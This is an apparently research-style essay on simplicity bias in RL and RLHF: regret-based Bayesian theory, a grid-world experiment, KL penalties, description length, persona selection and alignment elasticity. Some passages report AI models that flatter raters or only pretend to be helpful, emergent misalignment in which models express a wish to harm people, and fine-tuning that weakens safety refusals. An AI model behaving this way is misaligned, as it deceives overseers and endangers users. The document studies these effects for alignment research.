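Elliott and colleagues proved that an idealised Bayesian learner can prefer a simple policy with a lower reward to a complex policy with a higher one, and that it switches to the complex policy as it gains experience. They also trained agents on a small grid and found that complexity rose as performance improved. Their proof doesn't cover RLHF with a KL penalty, and their measurements support the general pattern better than its details.

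### Regret in place of loss

Pre-training measures a model against text that already exists. A reinforcement learning agent acts instead, and each complete sequence of observations and actions, called a trajectory $\tau$, earns a return $r(\tau)$. In RLHF, a trajectory is a response to a prompt and its return is the reward model's score. If $R(w)$ is the expected return of the policy with parameters $w$, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest expected return any parameters can reach, the regret is

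$$G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w)$$

Like the excess loss in pre-training, regret is zero for the best policy and positive for the rest. But regret is not the logarithm of a probability, so Elliott and colleagues convert it using a principle from control theory, which makes the probability of an outcome proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. After $n$ trajectories, a policy's prior probability is multiplied by $e^{-n\times\text{regret}}$, instead of the $e^{-n\times\text{loss}}$ used for pre-training.

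The exponential has some justification. Elliott and colleagues use a theorem by the statisticians Bissiri, Holmes and Walker to show that the exponential form follows if updating on one trajectory and then another must give the same result as updating on both together. The units of reward still matter. Doubling every reward doubles every regret, so the learner gives up simple policies sooner, even though the ranking of policies by reward hasn't changed.

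### Learning from data the policy generated

Agents learn from trajectories that they or their earlier versions produced. The average regret of those trajectories shows how well the old policies did, but the Bayesian learner has to judge every candidate policy, including ones that never acted. Elliott and colleagues solve this with importance weights:

$$G_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i(w)\,g(\tau_i), \qquad \rho_i(w) = q_w(\tau_i)\,/\,q_{w_i}(\tau_i)$$

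Here $\rho_i(w)$ is the weight of trajectory $\tau_i$, $w_i$ are the parameters of the policy that produced it, and $q_w(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $w$ produces $\tau$. The function $g(\tau)$ is the gap between the trajectory's return and the best expected return from the same starting position.

Suppose an old policy moved left three times, with a probability of 0.5 each time, and a candidate policy would move left with a probability of 0.9. The candidate is $(0.9/0.5)^3 \approx 5.8$ times as likely to produce this trajectory, so the trajectory gets a weight of 5.8 in the estimate of the candidate's regret. If the candidate would move left with a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.008. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the ratio depends only on the two policies' action probabilities.

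On average, the weighted estimate equals the candidate's true regret, but it can be very noisy for long trajectories. If a candidate makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the response's weight is about 145. The theoretical learner uses these weights, but the agents in the experiment trained only on trajectories from their current policy.

With a prior $\varphi(w)$, the learner's beliefs are

$$p(w\mid D_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

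where $D_n$ is the set of trajectories and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Elliott and colleagues call this a generalised posterior, because $e^{-nG_n(w)}$ is not the probability of any data.

### The free energy of a policy

The main theorem shows that, for large $n$, the free energy of a small region around a local minimum $w_0$ of the regret is

$$F_n \approx n\,G_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$$

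This is Watanabe's formula for supervised learning, with regret in place of loss. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes the shape of the regret around the policy. If a simple policy has regret higher by $\delta G$ and a coefficient lower by $\delta\lambda$ than another policy, it has the higher posterior probability until $n/\log n$ reaches $\delta\lambda/\delta G$. With a finite number of trajectories, the policy with the highest reward may therefore not be the most probable.

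The theorem assumes that no reachable trajectory earns more than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds whenever actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy, because some policy could then reliably reproduce any trajectory that earned a high return by chance. Elliott and colleagues corrected the assumption in a revised version after Edmund Lau found an error in the original.

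The tradeoff between reward and simplicity can fail when rewards depend on chance. Suppose two bets each pay 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The best expected return is 0.6, but a winning trajectory earns 1. Two policies that choose different bets are equally good, but luck will usually make one look better in a given sample. The difference in their total estimated regret over $n$ samples typically grows like $\sqrt{n}$, which eventually exceeds any complexity term that grows like $\log n$.

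When no trajectory can beat the optimum, every cost is zero or positive. If a weighted cost $f$ always lies between 0 and $M$, then $f^2 \le Mf$, so the average of $f^2$ is at most $M$ times the regret, which is the average of $f$. The noise therefore disappears as a policy approaches the optimum. This argument doesn't guarantee a bound at suboptimal local minima, so the theorem covers them only if they satisfy a similar bound separately.

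In text generation, choosing a token has a predictable result: the token is added to the text. With a fixed reward model and no KL penalty, no response can score higher than the best response to its prompt, so this part of the assumption holds. It also holds for RLVR with a reliable checker and no penalty.

Other conditions are harder to meet. The proof requires a bounded parameter space and a policy that is a smooth enough function of its parameters to have a power series. The network in the experiment uses ReLU units, which have a kink at zero and so no power series there. Language models and the grid agent also turn scores into probabilities with a softmax, which gives every action some probability at any finite weights. The policy can therefore approach the best one but never reach it, so the exact optimum lies on the edge of parameter space.

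### Three phases on a grid

In the experiment, a mouse looked for cheese on a 13 × 13 grid whose outer squares were walls. The mouse could move up, down, left or right, and reaching the cheese on move $T$ earned a reward of $\gamma^{T-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.98. Reaching it on the tenth move earned 0.83, and on the fifteenth, 0.75. In some episodes, the cheese was in the top-left corner; in the others, it could be anywhere.

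Elliott and colleagues trained a network with 15 convolutional layers to choose the moves, starting from random weights. They used REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that raises the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that follows. A run lasted 5 billion moves and about 8,100 updates. Because there are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, they could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

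Training moved through up to three long phases with quick changes between them. In the first, the mouse moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. This eventually took it to the corner, but it wasted moves pushing against walls. In the second, it headed straight for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on the way. In the third, it went directly to the cheese.

To estimate complexity, Elliott and colleagues trained 25 models with the cheese fixed in the corner in 40% of episodes. They chose this setting because it most often produced all three phases. As in the pre-training experiments, they estimated the learning coefficient by making small random changes to the weights, but they measured the rise in regret instead of loss.

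| Phase | Mean learning coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| To the corner | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| To the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Regret fell and complexity rose sharply at each change of phase. Elliott and colleagues tested whether complexity rose by the same amount for each unit that regret fell, and rejected this linear relationship with $p \approx 0.0001$ in the 23 runs that showed all three phases. The size of the weights doesn't explain the complexity estimates either, because it grew steadily throughout training.

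The estimates also fell gradually in the later part of the third phase, while the mouse's behaviour stayed about the same. Elliott and colleagues think training was moving to simpler representations of the same policy. That would lower the free energy, so it fits the theory. It also means that two networks with the same behaviour can have different learning coefficients, depending on how they implement the policy.

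The team tested this dependence further by estimating complexity only on episodes with the cheese in the corner. The second and third phases both have zero regret on these episodes, so reward cannot distinguish them. The estimate still often had a spike or a change of slope at the transition between them. But these estimates varied much more within and between runs, so this result is less certain than the main one.

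### Do the measurements fit the formula?

The rise in complexity agrees with the theory, but many other explanations would predict it too. Going to the cheese requires the network to use the cheese's location, while moving up or left at random does not, so almost any learner that improves gradually would pass through the simpler behaviour first. A stricter test is whether the formula predicts the three phases in the right order, given their measured complexity.

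Elliott and colleagues do not report this test, but their description of the phases is precise enough for a rough version. Policies that followed the three descriptions exactly would have regrets of about 0.51, 0.37 and 0. Moving from the first phase to the second lowers regret by 0.14 and raises the learning coefficient by 98, or 700 per unit of regret. Moving from the second to the third lowers regret by 0.37 and raises the coefficient by 203, or about 540 per unit. A Bayesian learner that favors the second phase over the first would therefore already favor the third over the second.

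At 5,000 trajectories, for instance, the free energies are about 2,800 for the first phase, 2,900 for the second and 2,800 for the third. The learner would go directly from moving randomly to finding the cheese, and heading for the corner would never be its most probable policy. Changing the units of reward would change when this happened but could not make the second phase preferable.

The January 2026 version of the study leads to the opposite answer. Its mean coefficients were 31, 107 and 562, with slightly different settings for the discount and for how often the cheese was in the corner. The same calculation with these coefficients gives the second phase the lowest free energy between about 4,200 and 10,300 trajectories. The order of the three estimates is therefore reliable, but their relative sizes are still too uncertain to test the formula.

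One reason may be the method of estimation. The learning coefficient is defined by the shape of the regret very close to a minimum, but the estimates seem to describe a fairly wide area around each policy, where the formula may not apply. Each estimate is the average rise in regret multiplied by 1,000, so 328.7 means that the random changes raised regret by 0.33 on average. That is large compared with the best possible expected return of about 0.86, and it makes the altered policies nearly as bad as one that only heads for the corner.

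The timing is also a problem. Each update used trajectories from 9,600 copies of the grid, more than the 5,000 at which the learner switches in the calculation above. Yet one run had not reached the third phase after 2,000 updates, or roughly 19 million trajectories. If the theory describes this training at all, an update must count for far less than the number of trajectories it uses, and nobody has worked out how to convert between the two.

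The discount's effect on timing agrees with the formula. When $\gamma$ is lower, wasted moves reduce the return more, so leaving the first phase reduces regret more and should happen earlier, as it did. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.97 to 0.98 delayed the second phase by about 250 updates, according to an equation the team fitted to its runs. In some settings with $\gamma = 0.99$, agents skipped the second phase altogether. But a larger difference in reward also gives gradient descent a stronger signal, so these results don't show that complexity caused the delay.

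### From the grid to RLHF

Elliott and colleagues' agent differs from an RLHF policy in ways that could change the result. It was not a language model, and its reward came from a fixed rule, with no human preferences or reward model. It also started from random weights, so it learned all its behaviour from this reward, whereas an RLHF policy starts with everything it learned in pre-training.

No theorem connects the posterior to gradient descent in either case. Elliott and colleagues deliberately solved only the Bayesian part of the problem and left its link to actual training open. A Bayesian learner compares all policies at once, but gradient descent can only move step by step from its current policy. This could explain why agents spent a long time heading for the corner even if that policy was never the best compromise between regret and complexity.

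They still expect the theory to matter for RLHF. A reward model may learn a shortcut because the shortcut is simple, and the policy's bias toward simplicity may then make the effects worse. They did not test this, and they leave the reinforcement learning of large language models to future work.

### What a KL penalty changes

The agents on the grid also trained without the KL penalty that standard RLHF includes. The theorem does not apply directly to training with this penalty, but its conclusion probably still holds near the optimum. No published proof covers this case, so the argument that follows is an inference from results about related problems.

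With a penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over several responses. In the earlier example with three responses, its average reward at $\beta = 1$ is 1.02, but the third response alone has a reward of 2. A single response can therefore have a higher reward than the best policy's average, which the theorem's assumption rules out.

Subtracting the penalty from each response's reward helps only at the optimal policy, where every response earns 0.68. If a nearby policy gives the third response a probability of 0.30, that response earns $2 - \ln(0.30/0.10) \approx 0.90$, which is again more than 0.68. Under any other non-optimal policy, too, some response earns more than 0.68, so the assumption fails however close the policy gets to the optimum.

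Ordinary maximum likelihood violates the same assumption, yet Watanabe's formula still holds for it. Elliott and colleagues explain that this is because maximum likelihood meets another condition, called relatively finite variance, which requires the variance of the estimated loss to shrink at least as fast as the loss itself as a model approaches the optimum.

The KL-penalised objective should also meet this condition. Its regret is the shortfall from $\pi^*$ derived earlier, written here as an average over responses:

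$$G(w) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi^*) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right]$$

Suppose $\pi_w(y) = \pi^*(y)\,(1+\epsilon_y)$, with every $\epsilon_y$ small. Each response's contribution is then roughly proportional to $\epsilon_y$, and the contributions cancel on average, leaving a shortfall of about

$$G(w) \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_y \pi^*(y)\,\epsilon_y^2$$

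The variance is also proportional to squares of the $\epsilon_y$, so it shrinks at the same rate as the shortfall.

This expression also shows why the geometry should match that of maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood minimises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_w)$. Close to the optimum, this divergence has the same approximation apart from the factor $\beta$. In the example, moving one percentage point of probability from the second response to the first gives a divergence of 0.000325 in the RLHF direction and 0.000326 in the other. Moving ten points gives 0.034 and 0.036. The two divergences differ greatly only for policies far from the optimum.

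*Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) proves that maximum likelihood has the same learning coefficient as the sum of squared differences in probability when there are finitely many outcomes and all have positive probability under the true distribution. According to *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), any function of the probabilities that curves upwards in every direction at the true distribution also has this coefficient. The RLHF divergence curves upwards in this way at $\pi^*$, so its coefficient there should be the same as if the network learned $\pi^*$ from examples by next-token prediction.

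Without the KL penalty, regret is proportional to the change in the policy near the optimum. Moving one percentage point of probability from the best response to one whose reward is lower by 1 gives a regret of 0.01, and moving ten points gives 0.1. With the penalty, regret near the optimum is proportional to the square of the change. If one parameter directly sets the size of the change, the range of settings with regret below $\epsilon$ shrinks like $\epsilon$ without the penalty and like $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ with it, so the learning coefficients are 1 and 1/2. In this respect, RLHF with a KL penalty is more like pre-training than like the experiment on the grid.

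The argument depends on several conditions:

- The network can represent $\pi^*$ exactly on the training prompts. If it can't, the closest policy may be different for each direction of the divergence, and the two policies may differ in complexity.
- The set of possible responses is finite, and $\pi^*$ gives each of them a positive probability. A limit on length makes the set finite.
- The prompts, the reward model and $\beta$ stay the same throughout training. Retraining the reward model changes $\pi^*$.
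- The policy depends smoothly on its parameters, and the policies that generate the data keep a reasonable chance of producing every response.

The penalty makes the first condition easier to meet in one way, because $\pi^*$ gives every response some probability and a softmax policy could therefore reach it at finite weights. But when $\beta$ is small, $\pi^*$ may give a response a probability of $10^{-43}$. The approximation holds only when a policy matches every such probability to within a small relative error, which no real model will do. The match with maximum likelihood may then be mathematically correct but apply only in a region too small to matter.

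The match also does not cover simpler policies far from $\pi^*$. Trading reward against simplicity means choosing between such a policy and a better one, so the formula needs the complexity of both. Around the simpler policy, the two directions of the divergence may have different shapes, and a policy may be a local minimum of one but not the other. Knowing the penalty is therefore not enough to predict when, or whether, RLHF would switch between two policies.

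If the formula holds for both policies, $\beta$ affects when the preference switches from the simpler policy to the one closer to $\pi^*$. Suppose the simpler policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$ is 0.01 higher and its learning coefficient is 20 lower. At $\beta = 1$ the switch comes at about 19,800 responses, as it does for the same differences in pre-training. At $\beta = 0.05$ it comes at about 527,000, because each unit of divergence counts for a twentieth as much. A weaker penalty would therefore prolong the preference for the simpler policy, as long as those differences stayed the same.

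### Easy reasoning in RLVR

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) also report a simplicity bias in reinforcement learning, but they use the term differently. Their theoretical study of RLVR, *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, treats reasoning as a path through a set of statements, and the model as a table of probabilities for moving from one statement to the next. A path is "easy" if the pre-trained model gives every step a high probability, and "hard" if at least one step is rare.

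For example, a model can work out whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 either by comparing the numbers from left to right or by doing the arithmetic. Both methods work here, but only arithmetic works for "0.8 + 3.1 > 2.11 + 1.0?". If training makes the model forget arithmetic, the harder method, it will fail on questions like the second one.

Bu and colleagues proved that four algorithms can do this without a KL penalty: REINFORCE, PPO, RAFT (which trains a model on its own correct answers), and GRPO (which compares each answer with others to the same question). Easy paths are correct on more questions, so they have a higher expected reward. The model also produces them more often, so they get a larger share of each update. Every update therefore lowers the probability of hard paths relative to easy ones, and with enough training that probability gets arbitrarily close to zero. The proof assumes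 exact average gradients and training times that grow exponentially with the number of steps in a path.

Simulations on a small set of paths showed the same effect. The table gives the percentage of each kind of path on the training task.

| Training | Easy and valid | Hard and valid | Invalid | Hard share of valid paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 21.7 | 8.1 | 70.3 | 27 |
| REINFORCE | 94.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 4 |
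| PPO | 91.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 6 |
| REINFORCE-style training that rejects easy questions | 49.6 | 17.4 | 33.0 | 26 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5 | 16.3 | 37.3 | 26 |

The KL penalty kept the balance between easy and hard paths close to the pre-trained model's, but left many more invalid paths than REINFORCE or PPO did. It also preserved performance on a second task that training did not reward. Valid easy paths on that task fell from 20.0% to 1.5% under REINFORCE, but rose to 54.2% under GRPO with a KL penalty.

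In this model, an "easy" path is one that is familiar from pre-training. Every path has the same number of steps, and the model stores each possible step as one number in its table, so an easy path is no simpler to represent than a hard one. If arithmetic had been common in the pre-training text and left-to-right comparison rare, arithmetic would count as easy under the same definitions. The proof doesn't use the learning coefficient or description length.

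The algorithms do not give up reward for simplicity here either. On the task used for training, the easy path was correct for 73% of questions and no hard path was correct for more than 13%, so a policy that must choose one path maximises its expected reward by choosing the easy one. On the grid, by contrast, the simpler policies earned less than the complex one that replaced them. Bu and colleagues also warn against applying their results directly to large models, because their setting leaves out much of how those models work.

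## What counts as simple when training starts from a pre-trained model?

Bu and colleagues' "easy" paths were familiar from pre-training but no simpler to represent than the hard ones. Anyone who extends the loss-and-simplicity account to RLHF has to decide whether this familiarity counts as simplicity. Description length gives a way to treat it as simplicity, because the length of a message depends on what the recipient already has. A recipient with a pre-trained model needs far fewer bits to reproduce some behaviours, but just as many as before for others.

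### Description length given a model

Suppose someone wants a program that answers questions as a polite expert would. If they write it from scratch, it must contain a vocabulary, a grammar and everything the expert knows. If it can call a pre-trained model, it may need little more than the sentence "Answer as a polite expert." and a few lines of code to put that sentence in front of each question. The sentence is 26 characters long, or 208 bits in a standard text encoding.

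Now suppose the program must answer in a new code that replaces each of 50,000 words with another word at random. Describing the codebook takes about 708,000 bits. Starting from a pre-trained model does not shorten this description, because nothing in the training text helps to predict a random choice.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this idea into a definition. The complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is

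$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it can use the model. Without the model, the shortest program has length $C(T_\delta)$. The difference between the two lengths is how much information the model contains about the task.

No procedure can compute these lengths in general, so the team looked for short programs and used their lengths as upper bounds. Each program was a Python script containing a compressed prompt, compressed fine-tuning data or a small set of additional weights. A script of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Without such a program, none of the study's three pre-trained models scored above 29.6%.

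Further training changes what is simple in this sense. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any improvement. This may be partly because post-training included GSM8K's training problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared only the models before and after all of post-training, so their result does not separate the effects of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

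### Short descriptions that are hard to learn

The shortest program is a poor guide to what gradient descent will find first. Answering in a cipher that swaps the letters of the alphabet is simple by the definition above, because the cipher takes only 88 bits to specify and one line of Python to apply. But *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that language models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in pre-training text. The network has to apply the cipher with its own weights rather than by running Python.

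Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that takes the training method into account. It uses prequential coding, but the coding starts from the pre-trained weights $\theta_0$:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The sum is the total loss on the labels, with each loss measured before the model trains on that label. The second term is the total loss the finished model $\theta^*$ would have on $n$ new labels. The difference is how much usable structure training has moved from the data into the weights.

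Suppose two behaviours start at a loss of 2 nats per label and end at 0.1. If the loss drops after 10 examples for one and after 1,000 for the other, their excess description lengths are about 19 and 1,900 nats. The pre-trained model already had most of what it needed for the first behaviour, but had to learn the second during training. Random labels have an excess description length near zero because the model learns nothing that helps it predict new labels, so a low value means "simple" only if the final loss is also low.

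This measure suits supervised fine-tuning and reward models, which both learn from labels, but not the reinforcement learning stage, which has no labels to encode. Even for fine-tuning, the proof that the measure is non-negative on average assumes that updates do not, on average, raise the loss on unseen data. InstructGPT's fine-tuning broke that assumption because it continued long after held-out loss had begun to rise.

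### Conditioning on what the model already represents

If a pre-trained model can already imitate a polite expert, RLHF may only have to make it do so by default. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call a precise version of this idea the RLHF conditioning hypothesis in *Interactions with other approaches*, part of their 2023 series "Conditioning Predictive Models". It holds that RLHF produces a predictive model that behaves as the pre-trained one would after learning that some condition is true. For example, giving a reward of 1 if a simulated camera image contains a cat, and 0 otherwise, would amount to conditioning the model on the image containing a cat. On this view, a behaviour is simple if a short condition is enough to specify it.

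Treating the reference model as a prior gives this hypothesis some mathematical support and also shows how strong the conditioning is. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability a human judge assigns to an answer being helpful, and the judge assigns 80% to one answer and 40% to another. At $\beta = 1$, the update doubles the odds of the first answer relative to the second, as Bayes' rule would for one observation. At $\beta = 0.02$, it multiplies them by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, as if the judge had made the same observation 50 times independently. Ordinary RLHF settings may therefore produce a much more extreme update than conditioning on what people actually said would.

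Another difficulty is that many conditions fit the same reward, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. A model trained to be helpful might condition on "This is a very helpful AI", but "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" would get the same reward. If people reward a model for beautiful images, it might learn to produce images that are beautiful, images that suit one rater's taste, or images that a flatterer would make to win the rater's approval.

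Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't change the relative odds of such conditions if they lead to the same answers on every training prompt. If the pre-trained model gives the helpful AI 20 times the weight of the pretender, the odds are still 20 to 1 after any number of comparisons on which the two would answer alike. Developers would need to know that ratio in advance, or find prompts on which the two would answer differently.

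Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the loss of diversity after RLHF counts against the hypothesis, because conditioning would not favour one of several equally rewarded answers. Models trained with RLHF may therefore differ from conditioned ones in other ways.

### Selecting a persona

Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic suggest that the condition is usually about a character. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many authors, fictional people and AI systems, which they call personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. An answer in the training data is evidence about what sort of character would give it.

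This explains emergent misalignment, the finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people. Careless or malicious characters are more likely than conscientious ones to write such code unasked. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the same answers no longer produce broad misalignment, because a helpful character would give them too. A simplicity measure based only on the answers would not distinguish the two cases.

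Marks and colleagues argue partly from simplicity. A pre-trained model already has flexible machinery for imitating people with goals, and post-training mostly requires behaviour that some human-like character could show. Adjusting that machinery is easier than building a separate system for pursuing goals, so they expect deep learning to favour reuse. They support this with evidence that models use many of the same internal features before and after post-training, but they do not measure how much simpler reuse is.

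They also consider the strict view that fine-tuning is only conditioning, and judge it somewhat too strong. In one test, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, and the model had to continue the message by reporting the result. One task was a probability puzzle that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and the other was a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model reported the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning request 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, the pre-trained version typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. An assistant's dislike of a task is no evidence about how a coin lands, so post-training had done more than supply information about the Assistant. Other research has found that a small share of internal features, under 1% in one setting, exist only after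 post-training.

Two studies of emergent misalignment test more directly how much the outcome depends on the pre-trained model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activations on the evaluation questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The researchers also varied the learning schedule to look for a run that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example.

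*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pre-training data in a small artificial world where each task had an acceptable kind of answer and a misaligned kind. The models trained on a mixture of the two, then on acceptable answers only, and finally for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. The pre-training mixture hardly mattered for an easy task, with misaligned answers then appearing in 15% to 18% of cases in other domains. It mattered more for a hard task, where the spread relative to the effect on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share of misaligned answers in pre-training grew.

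Both studies used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning might move a model further from its pre-trained state, since it has trained randomly initialised networks to play superhuman chess and Go without any human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect larger-scale post-training to leave more room for such departures. Their impression is that their model did not become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

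### A chain of Bayesian updates

Conditioning treats RLHF as a single update. A more ambitious view applies Bayes' rule to the whole pipeline. Random weights define a prior, pre-training turns it into a posterior, and that posterior becomes the prior for supervised fine-tuning and then for RLHF. If $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ are the strengths of the evidence that the three stages provide for a hypothesis $h$, then

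$$p(h \mid \text{all stages}) \propto p_0(h)\,E_1(h)\,E_2(h)\,E_3(h)$$

This would put pre-training and RLHF in the same framework in a strong sense. A behaviour would be simple relative to the pre-trained model if pre-training had made it probable, and its description length would be $-\log_2$ of that probability.

Some evidence fits the view that later training stages start from the probabilities set in pre-training. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

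However, pre-training produces one set of weights, while a Bayesian learner would produce a probability for every possible set. The trained weights do assign probabilities to texts, and perhaps to characters, so the chain can continue with texts or characters as its hypotheses. But then $h$ means a parameter setting in the first stage and a text or a character in the later ones, so the formula no longer describes a single calculation.

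Treating parameter settings as the hypotheses throughout creates another problem. A Bayesian learner would weigh the losses from all stages together. With 10 trillion tokens of pre-training and 100 million of fine-tuning, lowering the fine-tuning loss by 1 nat per token would justify raising the pre-training loss by at most 0.00001 nats per token. The learner could still change its behaviour a great deal in a chat format that the corpus barely contains. But ordinary fine-tuning does not revisit the corpus, so it cannot directly enforce this limit. The pre-training term in InstructGPT's objective partly addressed this.

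The chain also predicts how much data it takes to reverse training. If each positive film review doubles the odds that a model should write cheerfully, and each negative one halves them, undoing 10,000 positive reviews should take 10,000 negative ones, but real models need far fewer.

### Pre-training and alignment as rivals for compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain this fragility by the imbalance between a huge corpus and a small alignment dataset. They treat a language model as a compressor of all the data it has trained on. Each dataset becomes a tree of binary tokens, and the model knows the tree down to a certain depth and gives the more frequent responses shorter codes. The compression rate $\gamma^{D_i}$ of a dataset $D_i$ is its compressed length divided by its original length. To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues define a normalised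 compression rate,

$$\gamma^{D_i/D} = \log M - \gamma^{D_i}$$

where $D$ is all the data together and $M$ is the number of end points in the dataset's tree.

Their elasticity theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$, such as the pre-training corpus, a smaller alignment dataset $D_2$, and a still smaller dataset $D_3$ that disturbs the model. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ be very large and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$ very small. Then, as the disturbance grows,

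$$\frac{d\gamma^{D_2/D}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma^{D_1/D}}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the corpus is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the rate for the alignment data changes roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem assumes that the datasets are independent and that the response probabilities in each follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same parameters. Ji and colleagues call this choice of distribution the main theoretical limitation. A more serious limitation for RLHF is that the model compresses all three datasets jointly, as a Bayesian learner would, while real training uses them one after another.

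The direction of the change is also unclear. Ji and colleagues describe a lower normalised rate as better compression, but in their formula better compression means a smaller $\gamma^{D_i}$ and so a higher normalised rate. They interpret the positive derivatives in the theorem as a loss of performance, but under the formula as written they mean an improvement. The theorem can therefore support a claim about which dataset's rate changes faster, but evidence that alignment weakens has to come from experiments.

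Researchers have tested resistance, the idea that a pre-trained model is harder to move away from its original behaviour than to move back. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving three checkpoints along the way. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. Loss also depends on how predictable the target responses are, so differences between the responses may explain part of the gap.

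The other experiments tested rebound, a quick return towards earlier behaviour. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Scores fell quickly at first, then levelled off. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with higher scores but ended with lower ones. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was faster in larger models. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama pre-trained on more data.

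These results contradict the one-for-one cancellation in the chain of updates, but they do not entirely fit the spring analogy either. A pull towards a common resting point would bring the models' scores together, but by itself it would not normally make the model that started higher finish lower.

### Does elasticity apply to RLHF?

In almost all of these experiments, both the alignment and its reversal used supervised fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues repeated the film-review test using DPO for the reversal, but they still used supervised fine-tuning to produce the positive behaviour. They concluded that the choice of alignment algorithm does not affect elasticity, but the test shows only that preference training can undo supervised fine-tuning. The test used no reward model or reinforcement learning, and nobody tried to reverse a behaviour that RLHF had produced.

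Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came a little closer in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* by starting from released assistants instead of pre-trained models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen for having either large or moderate gradients. An example has a large gradient if training on it would change the weights a lot. The table shows how far each fine-tuned model was from the pre-trained model and from the original assistant, and how often harmful requests to it succeeded.

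| Model and examples | KL from pre-trained model | KL from assistant | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4 |
| Qwen, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Llama, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1 |
| Llama, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9 |

Large-gradient examples left both models closer to their pre-trained versions, as elasticity predicts, though Llama was still much nearer to the assistant. Many of these examples paired a question with a very short answer where the assistant would have given a long one, so the shift may partly reflect a change of format. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the assistant's weights towards the pre-trained ones. They found a weak tendency in the final layers and none in the middle layers, and call this evidence preliminary.

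Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation of rebound that does not depend on the size of the corpus. They split the effect of each fine-tuning step into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current output. If learning about one token has no effect on others, the rebound force is

$$F = -p\sum_i q^+(i)^2 + (1-p)\sum_i q^-(i)^2$$

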